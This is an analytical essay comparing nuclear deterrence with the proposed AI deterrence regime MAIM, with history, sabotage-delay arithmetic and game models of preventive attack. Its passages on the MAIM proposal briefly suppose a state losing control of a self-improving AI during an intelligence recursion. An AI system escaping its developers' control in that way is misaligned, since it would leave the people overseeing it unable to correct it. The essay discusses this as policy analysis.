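# Analogies and Disanalogies Between Nuclear Deterrence and AI Deterrence

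## What nuclear deterrence and AI deterrence are

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response that the attacker would find unbearable. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built enough well-protected nuclear weapons to destroy the other's society even after a surprise attack. Strategists called this condition mutual assured destruction (MAD). AI deterrence is a much newer idea, in which a state threatens to disable a rival's artificial intelligence project to deter the rival from using AI to seek dominance. The best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), appeared in 2025 and takes its acronym and much of its reasoning from MAD. How much the nuclear experience supports MAIM depends on what made nuclear deterrence work, to the extent that it did.

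### The basic terms

Deterring a state means persuading it not to do something it might want to do, while compelling it means making it do something it would rather not, such as stopping a war it has already begun. The RAND Corporation study *What Deters and Why* (2018) makes this distinction and stresses that a threat's effect depends on how the target government perceives it. Leaders who think that holding back would be worse than fighting may disregard even a strong threat. The study's main example is Japan, whose leaders chose war in 1941 despite powerful evidence that it would go badly.

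In deterrence by punishment, a government threatens harm that will follow even if the aggression succeeds. For example, it might warn that it will destroy the cities of any country that invades its ally. In deterrence by denial, a government makes aggression look unlikely to succeed, for instance by stationing enough troops in a small border state that nobody could seize it quickly. Some theorists think denial is more persuasive, because a rival can see troops but has to guess whether a government intends to carry out a threatened punishment. Most real policies combine the two.

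In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them, such as a missile salvo against bombers parked on their runways. A second-strike capability is a force that can survive such an attack and still retaliate. The clearest example is a missile submarine that the attacker cannot find.

A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems about to happen, as when a navy sinks an invasion fleet while it is assembling. An attack is preventive if it responds to a danger expected later, as the American invasion of Iraq did in 2003. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, explains that a government considering pre-emption has to judge whether an enemy attack is imminent and inevitable. For prevention, it has to predict what the enemy will be able to do and want to do years later, and intentions are hard to infer from satellite photographs.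 Disabling an unfinished AI project is preventive, so critics of MAIM call the strategy preventive war under another name.

### From monopoly to mutual destruction

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the Yale strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) called this monopoly "bound to be short-lived" and tried to work out what would follow it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, had described it as a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. Otherwise, even a guaranteed victory would not be worth the retaliation. He concluded that the first step in American security was to guarantee the ability to retaliate in kind, and that armed forces, which had existed to win wars, would now exist chiefly to avert them.

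Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation, or even just the belief that there was one, would be enough to deter an attack. He put little weight on how many bombs each side had, since the side with more would still suffer incalculable destruction. He dismissed the worry that a victim might not know who had attacked it, because with only two or three first-rank powers, everybody would know.

By the late 1950s many commentators believed that the nuclear balance would maintain itself, and Oppenheimer's image of two scorpions in a bottle was popular. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that they were wrong, mainly because a country's bombs deter an enemy only if the country can still deliver them after the enemy has struck. The paper came out as an article in January 1959 and was an instant sensation, according to The Defense Post (2024).

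The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten obsolete American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even if the ten bombers were kept in extremely strong shelters at ten separate places, the chance of any one of them surviving the attack directed at it would be around one in a million. According to the public record for 1956, American bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month each, or about four per cent of the time, and some flew without bombs, though many people believed that a third of the force was in the air at any moment.

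Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear, one after another. It must

1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime,
2. survive the enemy's attack,
3. make and pass on the decision to retaliate,
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel,
5. get through the air defences, and
6. destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

An attacker could study all six and exploit the weakest. Deterrence in the 1960s, he concluded, would be feasible but hard, and simply matching Soviet weapons would not address the problem.

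He thought two missiles then in development were promising, the submarine-launched Polaris and the solid-fuelled Minuteman, but warned that neither would guarantee deterrence. Both entered service in the early 1960s. Submarines hid part of the American force at sea, and widely spaced underground silos forced an attacker to hit the land-based missiles one by one. Protecting the country itself proved a poorer investment. Glenn Kent, then a brigadier general, spent most of a year analysing every means of limiting the damage from a Soviet attack. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, his study found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such defence with a larger attack, and for less money. American policy then shifted towards keeping a secure second strike.

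The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that violence coerces only if the victim can anticipate it and avoid it by giving way. A victim who will be hurt either way has no reason to comply. In a companion chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, he discussed threats that might sound like bluffs. Nobody doubted that the British would fight on their own beaches, but going to war with Germany over Poland was a matter of policy, and a threat of that kind needs something to make it persuasive.

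A university course chart, *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, gives rough dates for the result:

- American monopoly, 1945 to 1952
- a delicate balance, 1953 to 1961
- American superiority, 1962 to 1967
- MAD, from 1968

The chart sorts the years by what each side's forces could do to the other's, so it extends the monopoly past the first Soviet test in 1949 and dates the start of mutual deterrence to more than two decades after Hiroshima. It has question marks in place of an end date for MAD and next to 1985, which it lists as a year when the balance may have become delicate again.

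Those question marks reflect an ongoing dispute. The older view, which scholars call the theory of the nuclear revolution, holds that great powers have little left to compete over militarily once each side can destroy the other. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think this is a myth. According to a review for Air University, they argue that stalemate is hard to reach and does not necessarily last. An essay from the University of Virginia's Statecraft Lab makes the same case, noting that the Soviet Union, despite its sophisticated scientific base, needed more than a decade of arms racing to deploy a secure retaliatory force. Brendan Rittenhouse Green's history of the period, *The Revolution that Failed*, has added to such doubts. In *When the World's at Stake*, a War on the Rocks roundtable on Green's book, one contributor asks why the theory cannot explain the Cold War arms race if it is so powerful.

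*Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of several of the revisionist books, argues that some of their own evidence points to restraint. Leaders who are vulnerable to each other fear that a small clash will get out of hand, and that fear discourages war. The pressure to compete is also stronger for some nuclear states than for others. MAD seems to have been real, but much less settled than its name suggests.

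### The MAIM proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applied this history to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argue that a state watching a rival get close to it has reason to be afraid whether the rival's project goes well or badly.

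If a rival builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the technology would speed up all later military invention, and some of the inventions might undo nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions sensors that reveal submarines, ways of finding mobile missile launchers, and a missile shield good enough to stop retaliation. It calls the outcome a strategic monopoly. Other writers use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist its holder.

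A rival could also lose control of its AI. On this risk, *Superintelligence Strategy* focuses mainly on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely. It gives the example of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. The paper argues that a state running such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it, and that the consequences would affect every country. It adds that a slower recursion might still give one state a large enough lead to dominate. The argument therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it does require a lead that others cannot quickly close.

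Either way, Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before the project is complete, and they rank the possible responses as a ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, for which their precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Next come open cyberattacks, and then physical attacks on data centres, which they think will probably be unnecessary. At the top are wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. Most of this ladder is denial, because it aims to make the project fail. Only the top is clearly punishment, whereas MAD rested almost entirely on punishment.

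The authors think a state could not protect its project instead. They write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and raise spending to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal insiders could still get in.

"Superintelligence Strategy" compares this threat of sabotage to MAD. Nuclear rivals concluded that attacking first could bring about their own destruction. Similarly, the paper argues, states that seek an AI monopoly must assume that someone will disable their project before it nears completion. This vulnerability would exist alongside the nuclear one, and the hoped-for result is a temporary stalemate that postpones superintelligence. The paper predicts that states that want the benefits of more capable AI would accept inspection to be safe from sabotage.

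MAIM is both a description and a recommendation, and the two are easy to confuse. The description is that the regime already exists by default and states only have to recognise the situation they are in. The recommendation is that governments make the ladder of responses clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, open them to inspection and agree not to fortify them. The agreement not to fortify is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences and so kept themselves vulnerable. Its proponents grant that MAD, too, "demanded deliberate maintenance", but a condition that needs this much upkeep is hardly a default. Wohlstetter made the same objection to commentators of the 1950s, who he said treated deterrence as automatic when it had to be achieved.

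### How to test the comparison

An analogy supports a prediction only where the two cases share the features that produced the result. Missile silos and AI data centres are both large, expensive and visible from space, but those similarities don't show whether threats against data centres will keep the peace. A sensible way to test the analogy is to list the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, so far as it did, and check whether each holds for AI. Most of these conditions come from the strategists discussed above.

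| Condition | How it held in the nuclear case | What to ask about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The threatened loss outweighs any gain | Brodie: no victory would be worth the destruction | Does the loss of a project outweigh the prize of superintelligence? |
| The threat survives an attack | Wohlstetter: only a force that can strike second deters | Could a state still carry out its threat once a rival had pulled ahead or struck first? |
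| Everyone can recognise the forbidden act and its author | A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and Brodie thought the attacker's identity would be too | Can outsiders tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI, or sabotage from a fault? |
| Restraint brings safety | Schelling: the victim must be able to avoid the violence | Is there a level of AI work at which a state can stop and expect its rivals to leave it alone? |
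| The threat is believable | Schelling: some threats need help to sound like more than bluff | Would a government really attack the data centres of a nuclear-armed rival? |
| Neither side can escape its vulnerability | Kent: more attack cost less than more defence | Could a lead in AI, or better protection, put one side out of reach? |

A single "no" in the last column does not invalidate the comparison, because something else may substitute for the missing condition. Inspectors, for example, might reveal what satellites cannot. Even if every entry were "yes", the comparison would not be entirely reassuring. If Lieber and Press are right, nuclear deterrence met these conditions late and precariously, and AI deterrence that closely resembled it would do the same.

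Several kinds of evidence bear on the answers, and they differ in what they can establish. Comparing the structure of the two situations can reveal a mismatch, but not how much it matters. Game models show what governments would do given certain aims and beliefs, but not whether any real government has those aims. Calculations of balance show which numbers a stable stand-off would require, though the results depend on the accuracy of their inputs. Historical attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedents for the act that MAIM threatens, but there are few of them, and their circumstances differed.

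Studies of measurement can help establish whether a state could know what its rival has, which is a different task for warheads than for software. Statistics on past conflicts can show whether nuclear weapons coincided with more or fewer small wars, but they cannot easily show that the weapons were the cause. Economic data indicate what a country would give up by holding back. Surveys record what people say they would tolerate, and the history of the nuclear taboo, the norm that makes using the bomb unacceptable and not merely unwise, shows how such attitudes can become a restraint. War games put people under something like the pressure of a crisis and can reveal moves that no theorist had thought of, though the players know that nobody will die. Official statements, including those around the current US–China talks on AI, show what governments want others to believe about their intentions.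 Because deterrence depends on belief, even insincere statements are evidence.

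## Structural comparison: what is held hostage, what survives an attack, and what triggers the threat

MAD and MAIM have the same basic parts. Each state can damage something its rival values, would do so if the rival took a certain action, and hopes that fear of the damage will prevent that action. But almost every part works differently in the two cases.

| Part of the threat | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
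| Hostage | The rival's population | The rival's AI project |
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | AI development that looks like a bid for dominance |
| Timing of the response | After the harm | Before the harm |
| Effect of the response | Punishes the attacker but undoes nothing | Delays the project or makes it fail |
| Price of staying safe | Not attacking | Slowing, stopping or opening up the project |
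| What each side leaves exposed | Its cities | Its data centres |
| What each side protects | Its weapons | As little of the project as possible |

### What each side stands to lose

Under MAD, a state that refrains from attacking keeps everything it has, but restraint is less rewarding under MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, pointed out that a government that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed by sabotage. A government threatened with sabotage therefore might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

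Suppose, for illustration, that a government values superintelligence at 100 and must spend 10 to pursue it, and that successful sabotage would destroy the project but do no other harm. Continuing is worthwhile unless the sabotage has more than a 90 per cent chance of working, so a threat that only takes away the prize has to be nearly certain to succeed. Now suppose a nuclear attack would also gain the attacker 100, but retaliation would wipe out that gain and inflict a further loss of 10,000. Even a one per cent chance of retaliation then makes the attack not worthwhile. Brodie could therefore be content with a good chance of retaliation, because the size of the loss made up for the doubt.

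*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting advanced AI development, reaches the same view through deterrence theory. Denial deters a strongly motivated state only if it all but guarantees failure, and MIRI doubts that sabotage can do so. It accepts that cautious leaders might give up a gamble that is good on average if they expected to lose an enormous investment. Otherwise, MAIM would have to rely on the top of the ladder of responses, where rivals threaten things unrelated to AI. That would bring back a hostage of the nuclear kind and a much greater danger of war.

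The proponents have a better answer to the RAND objection. Replying to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. Rivals can threaten only the most dangerous route, an intelligence recursion, and so push the state towards slower methods. A state that complies gives up its fastest route but keeps the rest of its programme, which is clearly better for it than sabotage. This answer works only if the slower route is safe from attack. A state that expected its rivals to object to the slower route next would be back in the position that Rehman and colleagues described.

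The hostages can also be very unequal. A poor country's population is as good a hostage as a rich country's, but a state with no serious AI project has no such project to lose. Deterrence under MAIM is therefore mutual only between states with projects of comparable value. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

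### An attack as trigger, and development as trigger

MAD lets each side own as many warheads as it likes, and only an attack sets off the response. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, count this clear line as the first of seven features on which MAD depends. The others are that

- a state can see an attack coming,
- it knows who sent it,
- its means of retaliation survive,
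- the retaliation gets through,
- the weapons do not slip out of their owner's control, and
- everybody understands all of this.

They conclude that AI lacks four of the seven: the clear line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding. They leave the other three open.

Wildeford and Delaney worry that nobody could trace an attack carried out by AI systems. This matters less under MAIM, where the act that calls for a response is building the AI, and the owner of a giant data centre is rarely in doubt. The saboteur may be hard to identify, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that this does no harm, since the risk of losing a project deters a government regardless of who the saboteur is. That risk does deter, but in Schelling's account the victim also needs to know how to avoid the violence. A government that can't tell who damaged its project, or whether anyone did, can't tell what it would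 have to stop doing to prevent more damage.

Hendrycks and Khoja object more broadly to using MAD as the standard. They call the parallel with MAD a teaching device and say that the case for MAIM rests on the features of AI. MAD is built on retaliation, but MAIM needs no retaliatory force because it is closer to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. They call this approach pre-emption, though it is really prevention. The historical cases bear on whether such a threat counts as deterrence at all. They add that MAD kept the peace even though its assumptions were often under strain.

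Giving up retaliation, though, leaves a government less time to decide. A government with a secure second strike can wait when its radar shows something odd, because its forces will survive if the warning turns out to be real. A government that relies on disabling its rival's project beforehand has to worry about waiting too long, because a rival that reaches superintelligence first may be able to block any attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes this point and says that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". The Cold War stalemate came from each side's inability to strike first successfully, whereas MAIM would depend on a readiness to strike first. The RAND commentary, which Mazarr co-wrote, warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

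Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the fear comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if no one had heard of MAIM. They also think there would be time to react, since in most projections they know of, a recursion takes months to years to reach superintelligence. And the early responses on the ladder are small, so a mistaken one would not necessarily start a war.

The first part of the reply seems right. Critics of MAIM sometimes compare it with a calm world in which nobody feels threatened, and that world may not be possible. Mazarr does give a reason to expect something calmer, which is that he thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single moment will look like the last chance to act. That would weaken both the pressure to strike early and the case for MAIM. If he is wrong, the pressure is strong, and a published ladder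 of responses may reduce misunderstandings without giving anyone more time.

### Exposed cities and exposed data centres

MAD required governments to leave their own people unprotected. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed in May 1972, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States built its own beside missile silos in North Dakota and soon shut it down.

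A missile shield can make a first strike more attractive. If a country has 1,000 missiles and its rival has a shield that can stop 100, the shield is nearly useless against a full attack. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 900 of the missiles on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 100. The country facing the shield therefore has reason to build more missiles or to fire the ones it has sooner. By leaving its cities open to missile attack, each superpower gave the other some assurance that it wasn't preparing to strike first and escape retaliation.

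The MAIM proposal that states leave their data centres unfortified is based on this reasoning. Putting them far from cities would reduce the deaths from an attack, making the threat easier to believe and the aftermath easier to contain. Delaney's list of measures for those who favour MAIM similarly includes states forgoing the highest grade of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what a project was doing and stop it by hacking instead of with missiles.

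The ABM Treaty and MAIM differ in what they leave exposed. The treaty left people exposed but let each side keep hiding its submarines and hardening its silos. Each side could tolerate the exposure of its cities because its most valuable military assets were still protected. MAIM would expose the strategic asset itself. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a treaty requiring missile submarines to stay in port.

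The superpowers also lost little by giving up missile defences, which, as Kent had found, did not work very well. It is uncertain whether the same holds for data centres. If fortification is as slow and expensive as *Superintelligence Strategy* claims, states would give up little by renouncing it. They would give up more by renouncing security against hackers and thieves, because some of it is cheap and companies want it anyway. Weak cybersecurity would also expose a data centre to criminals, terrorists and every intelligence service in the world, including those of countries outside any agreement, whereas a city without missile defences is exposed only to countries with missiles.

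In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller notes that even a very low chance of success will not deter an attacker who has almost nothing to lose by trying. An invader always has a lot to lose, but an attacker would have very little to lose from some ways of interfering with AI. A state that made its data centres easy to attack without killing anyone would make MAIM's threat more credible, but it would probably also suffer more attacks, including over disputes unrelated to superintelligence.

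Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy that a government might prefer to staying vulnerable under MAIM. It could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, fortify them, and keep outsiders uncertain about their progress. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without close coordination, and it preserves a chance of winning. The leading country gives up the most by staying vulnerable, and MAIM depends most on that country's consent.

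Proponents reply that the alternative is worse for the leader too. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and money that the state would fall behind in the race. They add that a state that fortified its project while refusing all inspection would reveal its intentions, so its rivals could justify stronger measures. They expect governments to prefer a situation where each can see and reach the other's project to one where neither can.

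This argument is reasonable for bunkers. Burying a data centre takes years, everyone can see the digging, and the project stays vulnerable in the meantime. Mueller's chapter supports the argument in one respect, because an AI industry has so many points of attack that protecting some may only send the attacker to others. The argument is much weaker for backups, guards, background checks and good software. Those are normal precautions for any valuable business, and a rival could not reasonably read them as preparation for world domination. A ban on fortification would have to distinguish them from prohibited measures. The ABM Treaty did not require such a distinction, because missile interceptors are not a normal business precaution.

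### Three candidates for an AI second strike

The superpowers could tolerate having their cities exposed to attack because each could retaliate even after being struck first. AI deterrence might have an equivalent to this ability to retaliate, and the candidates differ in which attacks they could survive.

The ability to sabotage is the most obvious thing that could survive an attack on a country's AI projects. If one country disables another's data centres, the victim can respond in kind, because its hackers, agents and missiles are mostly somewhere else. But this ability may not survive the event MAIM is meant to prevent, a rival gaining superintelligence. That rival could perhaps close the gaps in its computer security, find the agents and stop the missiles, and the threat would disappear just when it was needed. Polaris submarines, by contrast, remained useful after the Soviet Union built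 its own missile submarines. Retaliation would also be lopsided if the country that struck first was behind, since it would lose a weaker project than the one it had disabled.

The ability to rebuild is a different sort of candidate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy inspired by the developments that steadied the superpower rivalry. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards, instead of launching at the first warning. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry and everything that industry depends on more resilient, and would prepare to counter the military capabilities that a rival might develop with AI. They present this as a way to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, not as a way to win the AI race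 or slow it down.

Mazarr proposes something similar, called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and each would hide, disperse, defend and duplicate parts of its AI industry so that neither had to rely on the promise alone.

A state that can rebuild deters by making an attack pointless rather than by punishing the attacker. This is deterrence by denial, used here against the saboteur. Such a state can also stay calm under suspicion, which may be the closest AI equivalent to the stabilizing effect of nuclear submarines. Mueller's chapter describes the drawbacks, most of which come at the start, whether or not an attack ever happens. Duplicated investment and tighter security also slow the work. A government that believes the first country to reach AGI will win everything will find those delays hard to accept.

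Resilience and MAIM are also incompatible, at least in their pure forms, because MAIM keeps the peace by making projects easy to stop, while a rideout strategy does so by making them hard to stop. A country that feared its rival's superintelligence might attack earlier or harder if it learned that the rival's project could withstand sabotage. The second part of Frelinger and Mueller's strategy partly addresses this problem, because a country confident that it can counter whatever its rival builds has less reason to attack. But it is hard to say how confident anyone could be of countering weapons that nobody has yet invented.

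The last candidate, the nuclear arsenal, already exists and is designed to survive a first strike. It would remain even if the country lost every data centre. The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not change the fact that nuclear-armed states are extremely hard to conquer. A state under pressure from a rival with superior AI could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war, so the rival's superiority would give it only limited power to coerce.

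If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons pose a problem for MAIM. A country whose arsenal still protects it can tolerate falling behind in AI, so it has little reason to risk a war by attacking its rival's data centres. The rival's arsenal also deters such an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Nuclear weapons therefore supply the second strike that MAIM otherwise lacks, but they mainly deter the sabotage that MAIM threatens.

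The case for MAIM regains strength if AI could defeat a nuclear arsenal, or if leaders believed that it could. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns of the first possibility in its title. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. This is one researcher's guess, but it rightly concerns what China will believe, since a mistaken fear can start a war as easily as a correct one.

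### Why AI is a production process and not a weapon

A warhead is a finished object that does nothing until someone launches it and is gone once someone destroys it. An AI project is a continuing process that uses chips, electricity, data and researchers to produce a series of models, each of which helps build the next. It has no single moment, like a launch, when the danger is released, and there is nothing an attacker could destroy that would remove the danger for good.

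A trained AI model is unusually hard to destroy because its owner can copy its weights, the long list of numbers that training produces, and store them in several places. MIRI points out that if saboteurs corrupt a training run, the developers can restart from the last good saved version. The people who know how to train models and the methods they use also survive the loss of a building.

Copying also works across borders. A spy who stole the design of an atomic bomb still had to find a country able to produce the plutonium, but stolen weights will run on any suitable chips the thief has. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. An unsigned comment below their essay, defending MAIM, treats theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the rivals without breaking anything. Nuclear strategy has no real equivalent to this. A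 country with far fewer chips gains less from the theft, because it cannot run as many copies or train the successor as fast, a point Delaney makes about China.

Compute is therefore the part of the process that an attacker can take away. Chips are expensive, slow to replace and impossible to copy. But losing them only delays the result, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute.

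### How much delay an attack buys

Suppose that a country is about to reach some dangerous level of capability when an attack removes 95 per cent of its compute, and suppose that it never replaces any of it. The remaining 5 per cent is one-twentieth of what the project needs. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of *r* every year, the remainder will be enough after *t* years, where *r* to the power *t* equals 20. In general, if a share *f* of the compute survives,

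t = ln(1/f) / ln(r).

The delay is about 2.7 years if *r* is 3 and about 1.7 years if *r* is 6. The same formula gives the delay for other attacks and other rates.

| Compute destroyed | Needs fall 2x a year | Needs fall 3x a year | Needs fall 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 95% | 4.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

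The attacker's efforts have sharply diminishing returns. If the target grows 3x a year, destroying 80 per cent of it sets its owner back a year and a half. To add roughly the same delay again, the attacker has to find and destroy four-fifths of what is left, which is likely to be the part the owner has hidden or protected best.

The value of *r* is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months in models from 2012 to 2023. This is a fall of about 2.8x a year, which implies a delay of 2.9 years for the 95 per cent attack. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time ran from about five to 14 months, which gives a delay of 1.8 to five years. A rate of 6x a year is slightly faster than the fastest rate in that range. The estimate is based on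 how well models predict text, and its data stop before developers began to get large gains from training models to reason step by step, so the present rate could be quite different.

Changing the example's other assumptions could lengthen or shorten the delay. Efficiency research also uses compute, so a country with a twentieth of its chips would run fewer experiments and might improve more slowly, unless it could borrow ideas from abroad. It would also have to take its surviving chips away from every other user. But any government would repair the damage. If the country doubled its remaining compute each year while the amount it needed fell 3x a year, the combined effect would be 6x a year, and the delay would shrink from 2.7 years to 1.7.

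The 95 per cent figure is probably the least realistic. Mazarr recalls the RAND commentary's point that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage works on a smaller scale. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the best-known example, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage removed 11 per cent of a country's compute, the delay would be five or six weeks, assuming growth of 3x a year.

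Delaney uses a standard between these extremes. He counts MAIM as happening if attacks or the threat of them slow American AI by at least six months, and he puts the probability of this at about 25 per cent. If compute grows 3x a year, a delay that long would require the loss of around 42 per cent of the country's compute, or 59 per cent if it grows 6x. Stuxnet destroyed a far smaller share of Iran's centrifuges. However, repeated interference with training runs might cause a six-month delay without destroying so many chips.

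Hendrycks and Khoja ask only that MAIM delay a dangerous superintelligence project for some years, until states can set up something easier to verify. A delay of two or three years would serve that purpose if both sides used it to negotiate. But if the rivals began with equal compute and the attacker kept working, the attacker would have the equivalent of 20 times its starting compute by the time the victim reached the capability it had been close to before the attack. The sabotage would have opened the kind of gap that MAIM is meant to prevent, and the victim would then have the stronger reason to attack. Delaney thinks that a country that attacked its rival's project while racing ahead with its own would probably provoke escalation, and that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would also be willing to limit its own.

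## Game models of the decision to attack a rival's project

A government that can sabotage a rival's AI project could instead bargain with the rival, which might offer a share of the technology or a promise of good behaviour. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when a bargain could satisfy both sides and when an attack looks better.

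### Why a rising state's promises fail

War wastes lives and money, so two governments should always be able to do better by dividing whatever they are fighting over roughly as the war would have. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* asked why they sometimes fight anyway. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises Fearon's two main answers. Governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and they have reasons to misrepresent it. They also cannot always commit to keeping a bargain. Delaney thinks both problems, especially the second, create a significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence.

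The commitment problem arises when power is shifting. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand better ones. Its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites as the canonical example a 2006 paper by Robert Powell, in which a shift in power causes bargaining to end in war even though both sides have complete information.

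Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 a year, and each values next year's prize at 0.9 times this year's. The prize is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. A war would decide which state keeps the prize permanently and would reduce each side's payoff by 1. If one state is declining and would win a war today with probability 0.5, its expected payoff from fighting now is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

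Now suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.1 next year. Fighting will then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so the rising state will have no reason to leave it anything. The most the rising state can offer is this year's entire prize, worth 1. The declining state attacks because attacking now is worth 4.

Both sides would do better under a permanent agreement that gave the declining state 0.45 a year. The agreement would be worth 4.5 to the declining state and 5.5 to the rising state, whereas war today is worth 4 to each. But the declining state knows that the rising state would break the agreement next year, when it could get 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 by fighting.

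The outcome changes if the shift is smaller or war costs more.

| Chance of winning next year | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peaceful offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Attack |
| 0.45 | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | A bargain exists |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | A bargain exists |

In the second row, the declining state could still get 3.5 by fighting next year. That is worth 3.15 today, and this year's prize brings the total to 4.15. In the third row, the risk of nuclear retaliation raises the cost of war to 5, so an attack is worth nothing.

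More generally, let *p* be the chance of winning now, *q* the chance next year, *V* the total value of the prize, *d* the discount factor and *c* the cost of war. The declining state attacks if

pV − c > 1 + d × max(0, qV − c).

With a war cost of 1, war occurs if *q* is below about 0.43, so a fall of about seven percentage points in one year is enough to cause it. Yet if the chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.1 by five points a year, a bargain would exist in all eight years, though the rising state would have to give up 85 per cent of the first year's prize. The speed of the shift therefore matters more than its total size. An intelligence recursion that packed a decade of progress into a year would be very dangerous, while the gradual, uneven progress that Mazarr expects would be much less so.

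Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Her argument, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, concerns private information, the first of Fearon's two causes. Speed may well ease that problem, but it makes the commitment problem worse.

The example also assumes that the winner of the war keeps the prize for ever, which fits conquest better than sabotage. Suppose an attack only keeps the balance even for three years, so that the attacker gets half the prize each year and nothing afterwards. Those three halves are worth about 1.36 today. If the attacker loses 1 by attacking, its net gain is only 0.36, and the rival could prevent the attack by offering less than half of this year's prize. If the attacker loses 0.1, its net gain is 1.26, which is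 more than the rival can offer. An attack that only delays the rival is therefore tempting only if the attacker loses little by it and it is unlikely to escalate, as is supposed to be true of the lower steps of the MAIM ladder.

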